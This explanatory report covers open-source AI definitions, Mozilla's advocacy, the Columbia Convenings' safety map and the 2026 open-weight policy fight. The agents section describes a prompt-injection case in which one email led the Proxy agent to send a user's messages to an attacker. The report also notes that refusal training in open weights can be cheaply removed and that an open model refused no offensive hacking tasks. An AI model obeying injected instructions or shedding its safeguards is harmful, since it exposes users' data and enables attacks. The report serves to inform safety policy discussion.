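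The Open Source Initiative's definition is the best-known yes-or-no test. A release fails if it lacks the code or the information about the training data, or if its license restricts what people may use the system for. *The Model Openness Framework*, which Matt White, Ibrahim Haddad and colleagues published in 2024, combines yes-or-no requirements with levels of openness. It has three tiers, each with its own list of required components. The lowest covers what people need to use a model, the middle adds tools, and the highest requires every component under an open license.

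Two safety filters from 2024, Meta's Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), show how the approaches differ in practice. Both are language models of similar size that check text for harmful content. The details come from a survey of filters in *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025), the paper of the second convening.

| Component | Llama Guard 3 (8 billion parameters) | WildGuard (7 billion parameters) |
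|---|---|---|
| Weights | Released | Released |
| Training data | Not listed as released | Released |
| Training code | Not listed as released | Not listed as released |
| Documentation | Model card | Model card and further documentation |
| License | Meta's own Llama license | Apache 2.0, a standard open source license |

On a gradient of openness, WildGuard clearly ranks above Llama Guard 3. It would also get a higher score, but readers couldn't tell from the total alone that the two differ mainly in data and licensing. Llama Guard 3 would almost certainly fail the Open Source Initiative's test, since the organization had already rejected the license of Meta's earlier Llama 2. To pass, WildGuard would still need to come with its training code. Outsiders can show that either filter blocks harmless messages, but they can search the training data for the cause only in WildGuard's case.

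Ai2 went further with its first OLMo language models in February 2024. According to Basdevant and colleagues, it published the full datasets, the training and evaluation code, the training logs and more than 500 checkpoints. Researchers can use these to study how a model changes during training, which they can't do with the finished weights alone.

Each method suits a different purpose. A law that exempts open source AI from certain duties needs a clear cutoff, which a gradient does not provide. A researcher checking whether a bias can be traced needs to know which components are missing. Scores are easy to compare, but EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, objected to a transparency index, arguing that scoring can make transparency a goal in itself instead of a means to accountability.

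The Open Source Initiative released its finished definition in October 2024, but the debate continued. OpenUK's *AI Openness Report July 2026* (2026) concludes that the definition "did not gain support" and that measuring each component separately is probably better. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026) likewise argue in a law review article that openness is "neither all or nothing nor inherently good or evil," and that lawmakers should be precise about which components they mean. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* grants that open weights are immediately useful to people who want to avoid depending on one vendor. But it reasonably objects that without the data and code, the original developer's choices become the defaults for everyone who builds on the model.

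### What the participants could not settle

The first convening's paper records a few points of agreement, including that open weights do not necessarily make a model open source, and a much longer list of disputes. Participants disagreed about whether developers should release models gradually, whether outside auditors should examine them before they reach the market, and whether anyone should publish the most advanced models at all. The group also left open whether AI needs new kinds of licenses and how to estimate the marginal risk of publishing a particular component.

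Participants disagreed about the value of training open models to refuse dangerous requests, an issue central to the safety debate. Developers often train models this way, but Basdevant and colleagues report that researchers had shown a malicious person can cheaply undo the training once the weights are public. They call the alignment methods of the time "worthless" for protecting released weights against such a person. Some participants concluded that refusal training is still worthwhile because it prevents accidental harm. Others objected to building any single set of values into base models, because no single set would suit every culture.

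A revised version, with Camille François as lead author, appeared in the magazine *Communications of the ACM* in 2026. The changes seem to be mainly in emphasis. The introduction, partly reprinted in The Living Library's *Unpacking Open Source Artificial Intelligence*, emphasizes a shared vocabulary more and again avoids listing definitive requirements. Columbia IGP's *Openness as Antidote* (2026) adds governance to the things that can be more or less open.

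In Mozilla's *A New Approach to Open Source AI*, published in August 2026, Surman says the framework treats openness as "a gradient rather than a binary." The 2024 paper was more neutral. It surveyed all three kinds of definition and presented the Open Source Initiative's test as a set of requirements that someone could add to the paper's own description. The graded description and the test are compatible, because a developer can describe a release in degrees and a regulator can still decide which degree is enough.

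### San Francisco: mapping the safety tools

More than 45 people attended the second convening, in San Francisco on November 19, 2024. The group was somewhat broader than the first, with participants from Google DeepMind and the US AI Safety Institute. Twelve of the attendees had spent six weeks preparing a 40-page background document. The convening aimed to produce practical help for developers who build products with open models, and a research agenda for the AI Action Summit in Paris the following February.

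François and colleagues concentrated on accidents and on misuse by people with little skill. They left out determined, experienced attackers and most of what happens before a model is finished. They chose this scope because they thought people debating openness focused on malicious users and overlooked harm from careless deployment. One of their examples is medical transcription software that inserted racial remarks and imaginary treatments into patients' records.

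Their map sets five kinds of risk (child safety, harmful content, bias, privacy and simple attacks on models) against five stages of work: collecting data, adjusting the model, filtering, testing and monitoring. For bias, the group listed test data and evaluation tools but nothing for adjusting, filtering or monitoring a model. It found no open benchmark for child safety. The available filters recognize known abuse images by a digital fingerprint, so they miss new ones, including those made with AI. Researchers also struggle to share test material because possessing it is illegal in many places.

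François and colleagues did not test the tools on the map, so an entry does not mean that a tool works. They point to research that found faulty or discredited methods in many tools in a similar catalog kept by the OECD, an intergovernmental organization.

#### Content filters

The group discussed filters in the most detail. An input filter checks a user's message before the model sees it, and an output filter checks the model's answer before the user sees it. Because users will not wait long, a developer might run a small filter on live traffic and a larger, slower one on stored logs or training data. Every filter blocks some harmless text and lets some harmful text through, and adjusting the threshold to reduce one kind of mistake usually increases the other.

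These errors affect some groups and languages more than others. Early versions of Google's Perspective API, a widely used toxicity detector, rated comments as more toxic if they contained words like "Black," "Muslim" or "gay," because those words often appeared in abusive comments in its training data. A separate study found that Perspective also overrated the toxicity of German text.

Of the 20 filters in the survey, 13 worked only in English. Only one could handle images, four came with their training data, and two could explain their decisions. These gaps are awkward for a community that presents cultural diversity and transparency as its advantages over the large companies. They are also a practical problem, because a closed model usually comes with filters that its developer runs, while people who build on an open model have to choose and install their own. François and colleagues called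 for a "cookbook" to guide them.

#### Agents

Filters that check one message at a time are poorly suited to agents, AI systems that take actions on a user's behalf. François and colleagues imagine a banking agent that can view balances, prepare payments and schedule them. Each ability is harmless alone, but together they would let the agent replace one suspicious $30,000 transfer with three of $9,999 at three in the morning. A safeguard would have to examine the whole sequence of actions to detect this.

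Agents also face prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent will read. Sayash Kapoor, who co-wrote the paper, found that a single email could make an agent called Proxy summarize a user's messages and send them to the attacker. OpenAI's Operator had more protection, including a second model that watched for suspicious content and a rule that users supervise it on sensitive sites. These measures also made Operator less independent.

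#### Five priorities and what followed

The research agenda has five priorities: involving affected communities in safety decisions, building more adaptable content filters, creating shared safety tools, protecting agents, and widening the definition of harm. The wider definition would cover people who never use a system but are affected by it, such as civilians in wars where armies use AI to select targets.

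Shared tools have the clearest follow-up. Columbia and Mozilla launched ROOST, which builds and maintains open source safety software. It plans to offer tools that match known abuse images, and review consoles where staff can label material and report it to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. These tools address a need on the map, though matching known images does not detect new ones. François and colleagues describe ROOST's aims but give no results.

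Work on agent safety also advanced, but mostly at companies protecting their own products. OpenAI and Anthropic had added defenses against prompt injection by the time the group updated its paper in April 2025. For community participation and a wider definition of harm, the paper sets out methods and questions but cites no comparable new project.

The agenda reached the organizers of the Paris summit, but its influence on the outcome is unproven. François and colleagues say their recommendations "informed" the summit, without naming a commitment or passage that the French government took from them.

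### Does safety belong to the system?

Both papers rest on Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's March 2024 argument that safety is not a property of a model. A model often lacks the information needed to judge a request. For example, a request to write an email from a bank doesn't show whether the person asking works there. The same transcription model might also be convenient in a newsroom but dangerous in a hospital. On this view, developers can learn little about the harm a model will do by testing it in isolation, and should look at who uses it, for what, and with which protections.

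This is convincing for accidents. The developer of a hospital product wants it to be safe, controls the surrounding software and can add filters, human review and monitoring. An open model may even help, since the developer can inspect more of it and no supplier can change it without warning.

Deliberate misuse is different, because whoever downloads the weights controls the rest of the system. Someone who wants harmful output can leave out filters such as Llama Guard, delete the system prompt and cheaply train away the refusals. If most of a product's safety comes from the layers around the model, a company that publishes its weights gives up control of most of those protections. Mozilla's argument for open models therefore also explains why a closed service can be safer against some kinds of abuse.

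Defenders of openness can reply that the system also includes the outside defenses, such as email filters, that researchers count when they study marginal risk. This reply is fair for some threats but weakest for fake sexual images of real people, which Basdevant and colleagues themselves describe in a footnote as inherently risky.

The second convening did not resolve the problem, since it had left skilled attackers out of its scope. Its map does include one attempt at a solution, Tampering Attack Resistance, a method meant to make safeguards in open weights hard to remove. But this method changes the model itself. François and colleagues also concede that the safety of the underlying model "remains crucial," which is more defensible than saying that safety is not a model property at all.

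In October 2025, two McGill University researchers applied the same reasoning to openness in *When Openness Fails* (Paris and Rismani 2025). They drew on system safety, an engineering discipline that developed around aircraft and cars. Its practitioners look for the causes of accidents in how people, machines and rules interact, as well as in broken parts. Paris and Rismani separate three things that people call openness: the properties of a release (such as its license), the actions it makes possible (such as modifying the model) and the effects people want from it (such as independence from large companies). The first does not guarantee the other two. For example, a license may allow everyone to modify a model even though few can afford the computing power to do so.

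They illustrate this with an invented case. An organization builds a language model for a minority's dialect and publishes the weights, code, training data and documentation under a permissive license, so it would do well on almost any checklist. The release could still fail in five ways:

- Local people may lack the money or training to adapt the model.
- Regulation or discrimination may keep them out of the places where developers share knowledge.
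- They may not realize that "open source" means they can download and change it.
- Another organization may own the training data and refuse to release later versions or remove anyone's information.
- Local institutions may get the model working but remain dependent on the original developer to maintain it.

Because the scenario is fictional, it shows how openness could fail but not how often it does. Paris and Rismani also focus on whether openness delivers its benefits, and say little about people who misuse weights. Their argument still challenges the list of 15 benefits from the first convening. If a model's safety depends on its setting, so do the competition, accountability and independence that Mozilla expects from publishing it, and Mozilla's claims about those benefits also need evidence from actual releases.

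## A smaller foundation and the 2026 fight over open-weight models (late 2024 to December 2026)

The Mozilla Foundation was shrinking when the second Columbia Convening met in November 2024. That October and November, it cut about 30% of its staff and closed its advocacy and global programs divisions. Mozilla said its advocacy would continue, but the Foundation no longer had a division devoted to the public campaigns that the 2020 agenda had relied on to create demand for trustworthy products.

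The Foundation still funds individuals. Longterm Wiki, a third-party database, lists up to ten Mozilla fellowships for 2026 for work on data, open infrastructure and AI auditing. Each is worth $100,000 or $125,000, so the total is at most $1.25 million.

Two executives now make most of Mozilla's public case for openness. Surman tends to address governments. Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, speaks more to developers, as in the conference conversation that O'Reilly Media's *Owners, Not Renters* (2026) is based on. Krikorian also sits on the boards of the Foundation and Mozilla.ai.

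### Counting open models

Much of their evidence comes from *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), which Mozilla published in July and revised in September. It draws on a survey of 1,494 developers by the research firm SlashData and a dataset of 100 trillion tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), according to Carey (2026) in *Mozilla Report*. The dataset comes from OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many models.

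Mozilla (2026) announced in July that open models were "no longer playing catch-up," because the performance gap had narrowed to 3%. But Civic Tech Field Guide's *Mozilla's State of Open Source AI report* (2026) notes that the gap had recently grown from zero. In the September edition, the best open model was three points behind the closed leader on a general index and cost 60% as much. Closed models kept larger leads on some tasks. In one test of finding several facts in a very long text, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89% and the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro scored 41%.

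The survey supports Mozilla's older view that open models lack usable products. Mozilla reports that 79% of developers use open models but only 51% have deployed them in production, compared with 63% for closed models. Only 17% of respondents named poor model performance as a major challenge. Mozilla attributes the shortfall to missing tools. However, the most common complaint, at 27%, was the cost of infrastructure and computing, which better tools can only partly reduce.

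Mozilla also checked 16 notable open releases against the Open Source Initiative's definition, and none supplied the information about training data that the definition requires. Fully open projects exist, and Krikorian's introduction praises a Swiss public model that came with its weights, data and training code. But most of the success Mozilla documents as "open source AI" belongs to open-weight models, which people can test and modify without being able to see what went into them. This weakens the claim by Surman (2026), in *Mozilla President*, that with open source AI "anyone can look under the hood."

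#### A third of what?

Mozilla's most quoted numbers are open models' shares of usage and revenue. In the July announcement, Mozilla put these at "roughly a third of real-world AI usage" and 4% of revenue. Two weeks later, Krikorian (2026) wrote in *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?* that open models do "about a third of the world's AI work."

The data do not show that. Civic Tech Field Guide describes the figure as a third of the tokens that pass through OpenRouter, and Mozilla's September edition labels an OpenRouter chart "Routed traffic only." OpenRouter's data exclude people who use ChatGPT or Gemini in the companies' own apps and businesses that buy access directly from a developer. They also exclude people who run open models on their own machines, so the omissions bias the figure in both directions. But people use a routing service partly to switch models easily, which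 probably makes them more willing than most to try a cheap open one.

Even the number is uncertain. The Open Source Initiative cites the same Mozilla report for a 20% share of token volume. Surman was more careful than Krikorian, crediting a study by OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz when he said the share rose from 1–2% of tokens in late 2024 to nearly 30% by mid-2025. That study, apparently *State of AI* (2026), examines which models people choose for which tasks.

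If the revenue and usage figures described the same market, a token from an open model would bring in about one-twelfth as much revenue as a token from a closed one, or one-sixth if the usage share is 20%. Low prices could explain much of this gap, and people who run the weights themselves may pay the developer nothing.

OpenRouter's data is better evidence of a trend among its own users. In August 2026 DeepSeek overtook Google as the service's most requested provider, ending Google's 51 weeks in first place. Eight of the ten models with the most tokens that month had open weights, and Chinese companies built seven of those eight. The open models gaining ground on OpenRouter are therefore largely Chinese, which worried people in Washington.

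### Kimi K3 and the July letter

The Chinese developer Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, according to Tunguz, an investor who writes about technology. Moonshot promised to publish the 2.8-trillion-parameter model's weights by the end of the month. The launch came amid talk in Washington of restricting Chinese open-weight models.

On July 24, Nvidia, Microsoft, Mozilla and others published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). It had 25 signatories that day, and Krikorian counted 35 companies a week later. An August version of the letter lists about 270 signatories, including Google, Amazon and OpenAI but not Anthropic.

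The signers conceded more than the Joint Statement had in 2023. They wrote that open weights carry "real and distinct risks," since the developer loses control of them and modified versions are hard to trace. But they argued that attackers will use advanced AI anyway, so defenders need models of similar strength, and that closed models can also fail in ways outsiders cannot detect. They concluded that publishing weights might be among the best ways to make AI safe and secure. Krikorian cited this conclusion as a main reason Mozilla signed, despite its differences with many other signatories.

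The letter also asked the government to give startups and researchers more access to computing power, and to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. It defended distillation, the practice of training one model on another's outputs, but accepted that unlawful copying from closed models is a legitimate concern. The letter doesn't mention China or give a rule for deciding when a model is too dangerous to publish. The same rule was missing in 2023. In Mozilla's August post on the openness framework, Surman still listed where guardrails should sit among the questions "very much up for discussion."

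Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that his company had never sought a ban on open models. He wanted mandatory testing of all models, open and closed. This differs from a ban because an open model that passed could still be published. But the same test could be harder for an open model, which would have to pass without the monitoring and filters that protect a closed one. If the testing requirement had legal force, it would amount to a ban on any open model that failed. Whether that is reasonable depends on how dangerous a model must be to fail.

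The restrictions did not come that summer. In the September edition of Mozilla's report, Krikorian wrote that Washington had "debated a ban and declined it" and that a major American lab had started publishing weights again.

The dispute resumed in November, when the Republican chairs of two House committees reported that American companies were adopting Chinese open-weight models because they are cheap, easy to customize and work well. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (The Record, 2026) lists Airbnb and DoorDash among their examples. DoorDash had signed the August version of the letter. The chairmen called the trend a security risk and warned that removing the models later would take years. They recommended barring the Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American open models.

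Those proposals concern who built a model and where people use it, so they are narrower than a ban on publishing weights. They also share the letter's goal of a stronger American open ecosystem. Congress can bar federal contractors from running a Moonshot model, even though it cannot make Moonshot withdraw it.

### What a revoke switch can do

Krikorian accepts the old objection that nobody can take back published weights, but questions how much protection closed models give. He argues that a closed developer's power to cut off a user comes from its contract with that user, so it applies only to the developer's own customers, and the attackers Amodei has in mind "were never customers." Most of the labs that publish very capable weights are beyond the US government's reach, and Hugging Face already hosts two million open models.

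This argument is right once attackers can download an equally capable model, because a criminal banned from Claude by Anthropic then loses little. It fails while only closed models have a dangerous ability, since a developer can deny someone that ability by refusing them an account. Some attackers do become customers, and the developer can spot and remove them.

Very few of the two million models are close to the frontier. By Mozilla's own figures, the best model that runs on a single graphics processor scores 23 points below the top of the index. The number of models therefore matters less than how long closed models stay ahead and what defenders do with that time.

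#### Measuring the lead

Researchers usually measure closed models' lead by how long ago a closed model first matched the best open one. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used a general index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The research group Epoch AI used its own indexes, one for general ability in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) and one for cybersecurity in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026). The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own hacking tests for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. An analysis on the forum LessWrong, *How far behind are open models?*, combined 17 benchmarks.

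| Source | Ability tested | How far open models trail |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General, December 3, 2026 | 93 days (Kimi K3.1 Pro); 177 days (Amazon Ergo, the best American open model) |
| Edwards and Emberson | General, January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Various | 4–6 months on public benchmarks; 8–10 months on private ones |
| AISI | Cybersecurity, July 2026 | 4–7 months |
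| Lee and Barry | Cybersecurity, October 2026 | 6–7 months |

The general figures probably understate the lag for security. The recent cyber estimates are mostly longer, and the lag is also longer on private benchmarks, whose questions developers cannot easily train on. Raschka's figures also leave out models that labs have built but not released.

The measured gap also depends on the date. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4 and 93 days behind on December 3, because time had passed and it was still the best open model. There is no single clear trend either. AISI had measured a cyber gap of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so by its tests the gap shrank. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average general lag of about three months in October 2025, slightly less than in 2026.

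AISI's most concrete evidence comes from simulated networks. One attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, got as far as Anthropic's Opus 4.5, which came out almost seven months earlier. A run cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with Opus. The network had no active defenders, so the test doesn't show that either model could break into a well-protected company. But safeguards barely slowed the open models. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes a similar result from the nonprofit SaferAI, whose tests found that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks.

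#### Did the lead help?

Closed models' lead over open ones protects people only if defenders get access first and act on what they learn. In April 2026, Anthropic gave only selected defenders access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could build sophisticated cyberattacks on its own. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), written for Anthropic five months later, says those defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before attackers had a comparable model. By the time the paper appeared, Z.ai had released GLM-5.3, whose weights anyone could download.

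This is a company's account of its own program, and finding a flaw does not fix it. It is still a good counterexample to Krikorian's argument, because Anthropic's control over access limited people who had never been its customers.

Fixes also take time to reach users. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Ament, Edelman and colleagues at Epoch AI, 2026) found that GLM-5.3 could exploit flaws in Mozilla's Firefox after the fixes were public but before users had received them.

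The harm so far is hard to judge. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026), who supports open models, revisited his earlier claim that the world would have been more or less fine if the weights of Mythos had become public in April. Writing after a run of serious vulnerability disclosures in October, he largely kept his view but said he was "nervous about it" and doubted that "fine" was the right word for an expensive and turbulent adjustment. He added that finding an exploit is only one step in an attack.

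A head start of a few months therefore has some value, though nobody has shown how much harm it prevented. This is a stronger reason to delay the release of the most dangerous models than to ban open weights, since defenders also benefit once they can run capable models cheaply and privately.

### Control moves to the harness

Krikorian's second argument is that the fight over weights is aimed at the wrong target. He points to the agentic harness, the software around a model that controls what it can see, remember and do. Two developers could use the same open model, one for a scam-call operation and the other for a nurse-advice line, and the difference would be in the harness. As models become cheaper and easier to swap, he expects power to move to whoever owns the harness.

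He compares the danger to what happened to farmers who bought tractors and then found that the manufacturer controlled the software. An AI assistant that stores years of a person's emails, plans and preferences could be just as hard to leave. He advises developers to build on open harnesses, store memory in portable formats, keep a second model ready, and support open models from different regions.

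This is good advice even for someone who rejects Mozilla's position on weights. A company can use an open harness with a closed model and still keep the option of leaving. Publishing a harness also carries less irreversible risk than publishing a dangerous model, because most of the dangerous ability is in the model. However, an open model inside a closed harness can leave its users locked in.

Krikorian uses the harness to explain why open models earn so little, but the price difference alone may explain it. The scammers would write their own harness, so his example also does not help with deliberate misuse, a problem the Columbia Convenings had left unresolved.

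### A coalition of middle powers

Surman applies the worry about dependence to whole countries. In June 2026 he argued that a coalition of "middle-power" nations, such as Canada and EU members, should build open source AI together. His example was the US government's suspension of access to Mythos, which had alarmed governments and companies elsewhere. Krikorian plays down the power to revoke access because it cannot stop outsiders, while Surman fears the harm it can do to legitimate users. Both can be right, and together their arguments are stronger against depending on one foreign supplier than against controlling dangerous models.

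Surman points to real policy commitments. Canada's AI strategy prioritizes open source, the EU has promised to favor it in government purchasing, and Britain has announced a fund for open source developers. He is less convincing when he argues that such a coalition can match the leading labs. He names strategies but no leading model these governments have built together, and by Raschka's measure the best open models in December came from China and the United States. Middle powers could adapt those models and run them on their own machines, which would protect them from being cut off, but they would still depend on foreign companies for the next version.

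Mozilla's political positions are also in tension. Surman wrote that a pro-human future "can only be built" by a middle-power coalition. Less than a month later, Mozilla signed a letter with Microsoft, Meta and Palantir that said the United States should lead. The signatories allied because they all opposed restrictions, but they do not all want the same thing from openness.

### Who stands to gain

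Anthropic sells access to closed models, so rules that slowed cheap open rivals would help it. Many of the letter's signatories had equally clear commercial interests. Nvidia sells chips to people who run open models, Microsoft and Amazon rent out computing power, and Meta and Mistral have published their own weights. But OpenAI and Google also make much of their AI money from closed models, and both had signed by August, so a company's position can't be reliably predicted from its business model.

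Krikorian suggests that the loudest safety arguments came just as models became cheap enough to threaten the closed labs, though he says this isn't evidence of a conspiracy. That timing is doubtful even by his own account, since he traces the dispute to Amodei's 2023 warning to Congress.

Mozilla has money at stake too. On September 16, 2026, Mozilla (2026) announced a partnership between Firefox and Mistral, less than two months after both had signed the letter. Krikorian also sits on the board of Mozilla.ai, which makes a tool that routes requests among different companies' models and an agent that carries out tasks across a user's applications. Developers who follow his advice to keep a second model ready and avoid closed harnesses are potential customers for these products.
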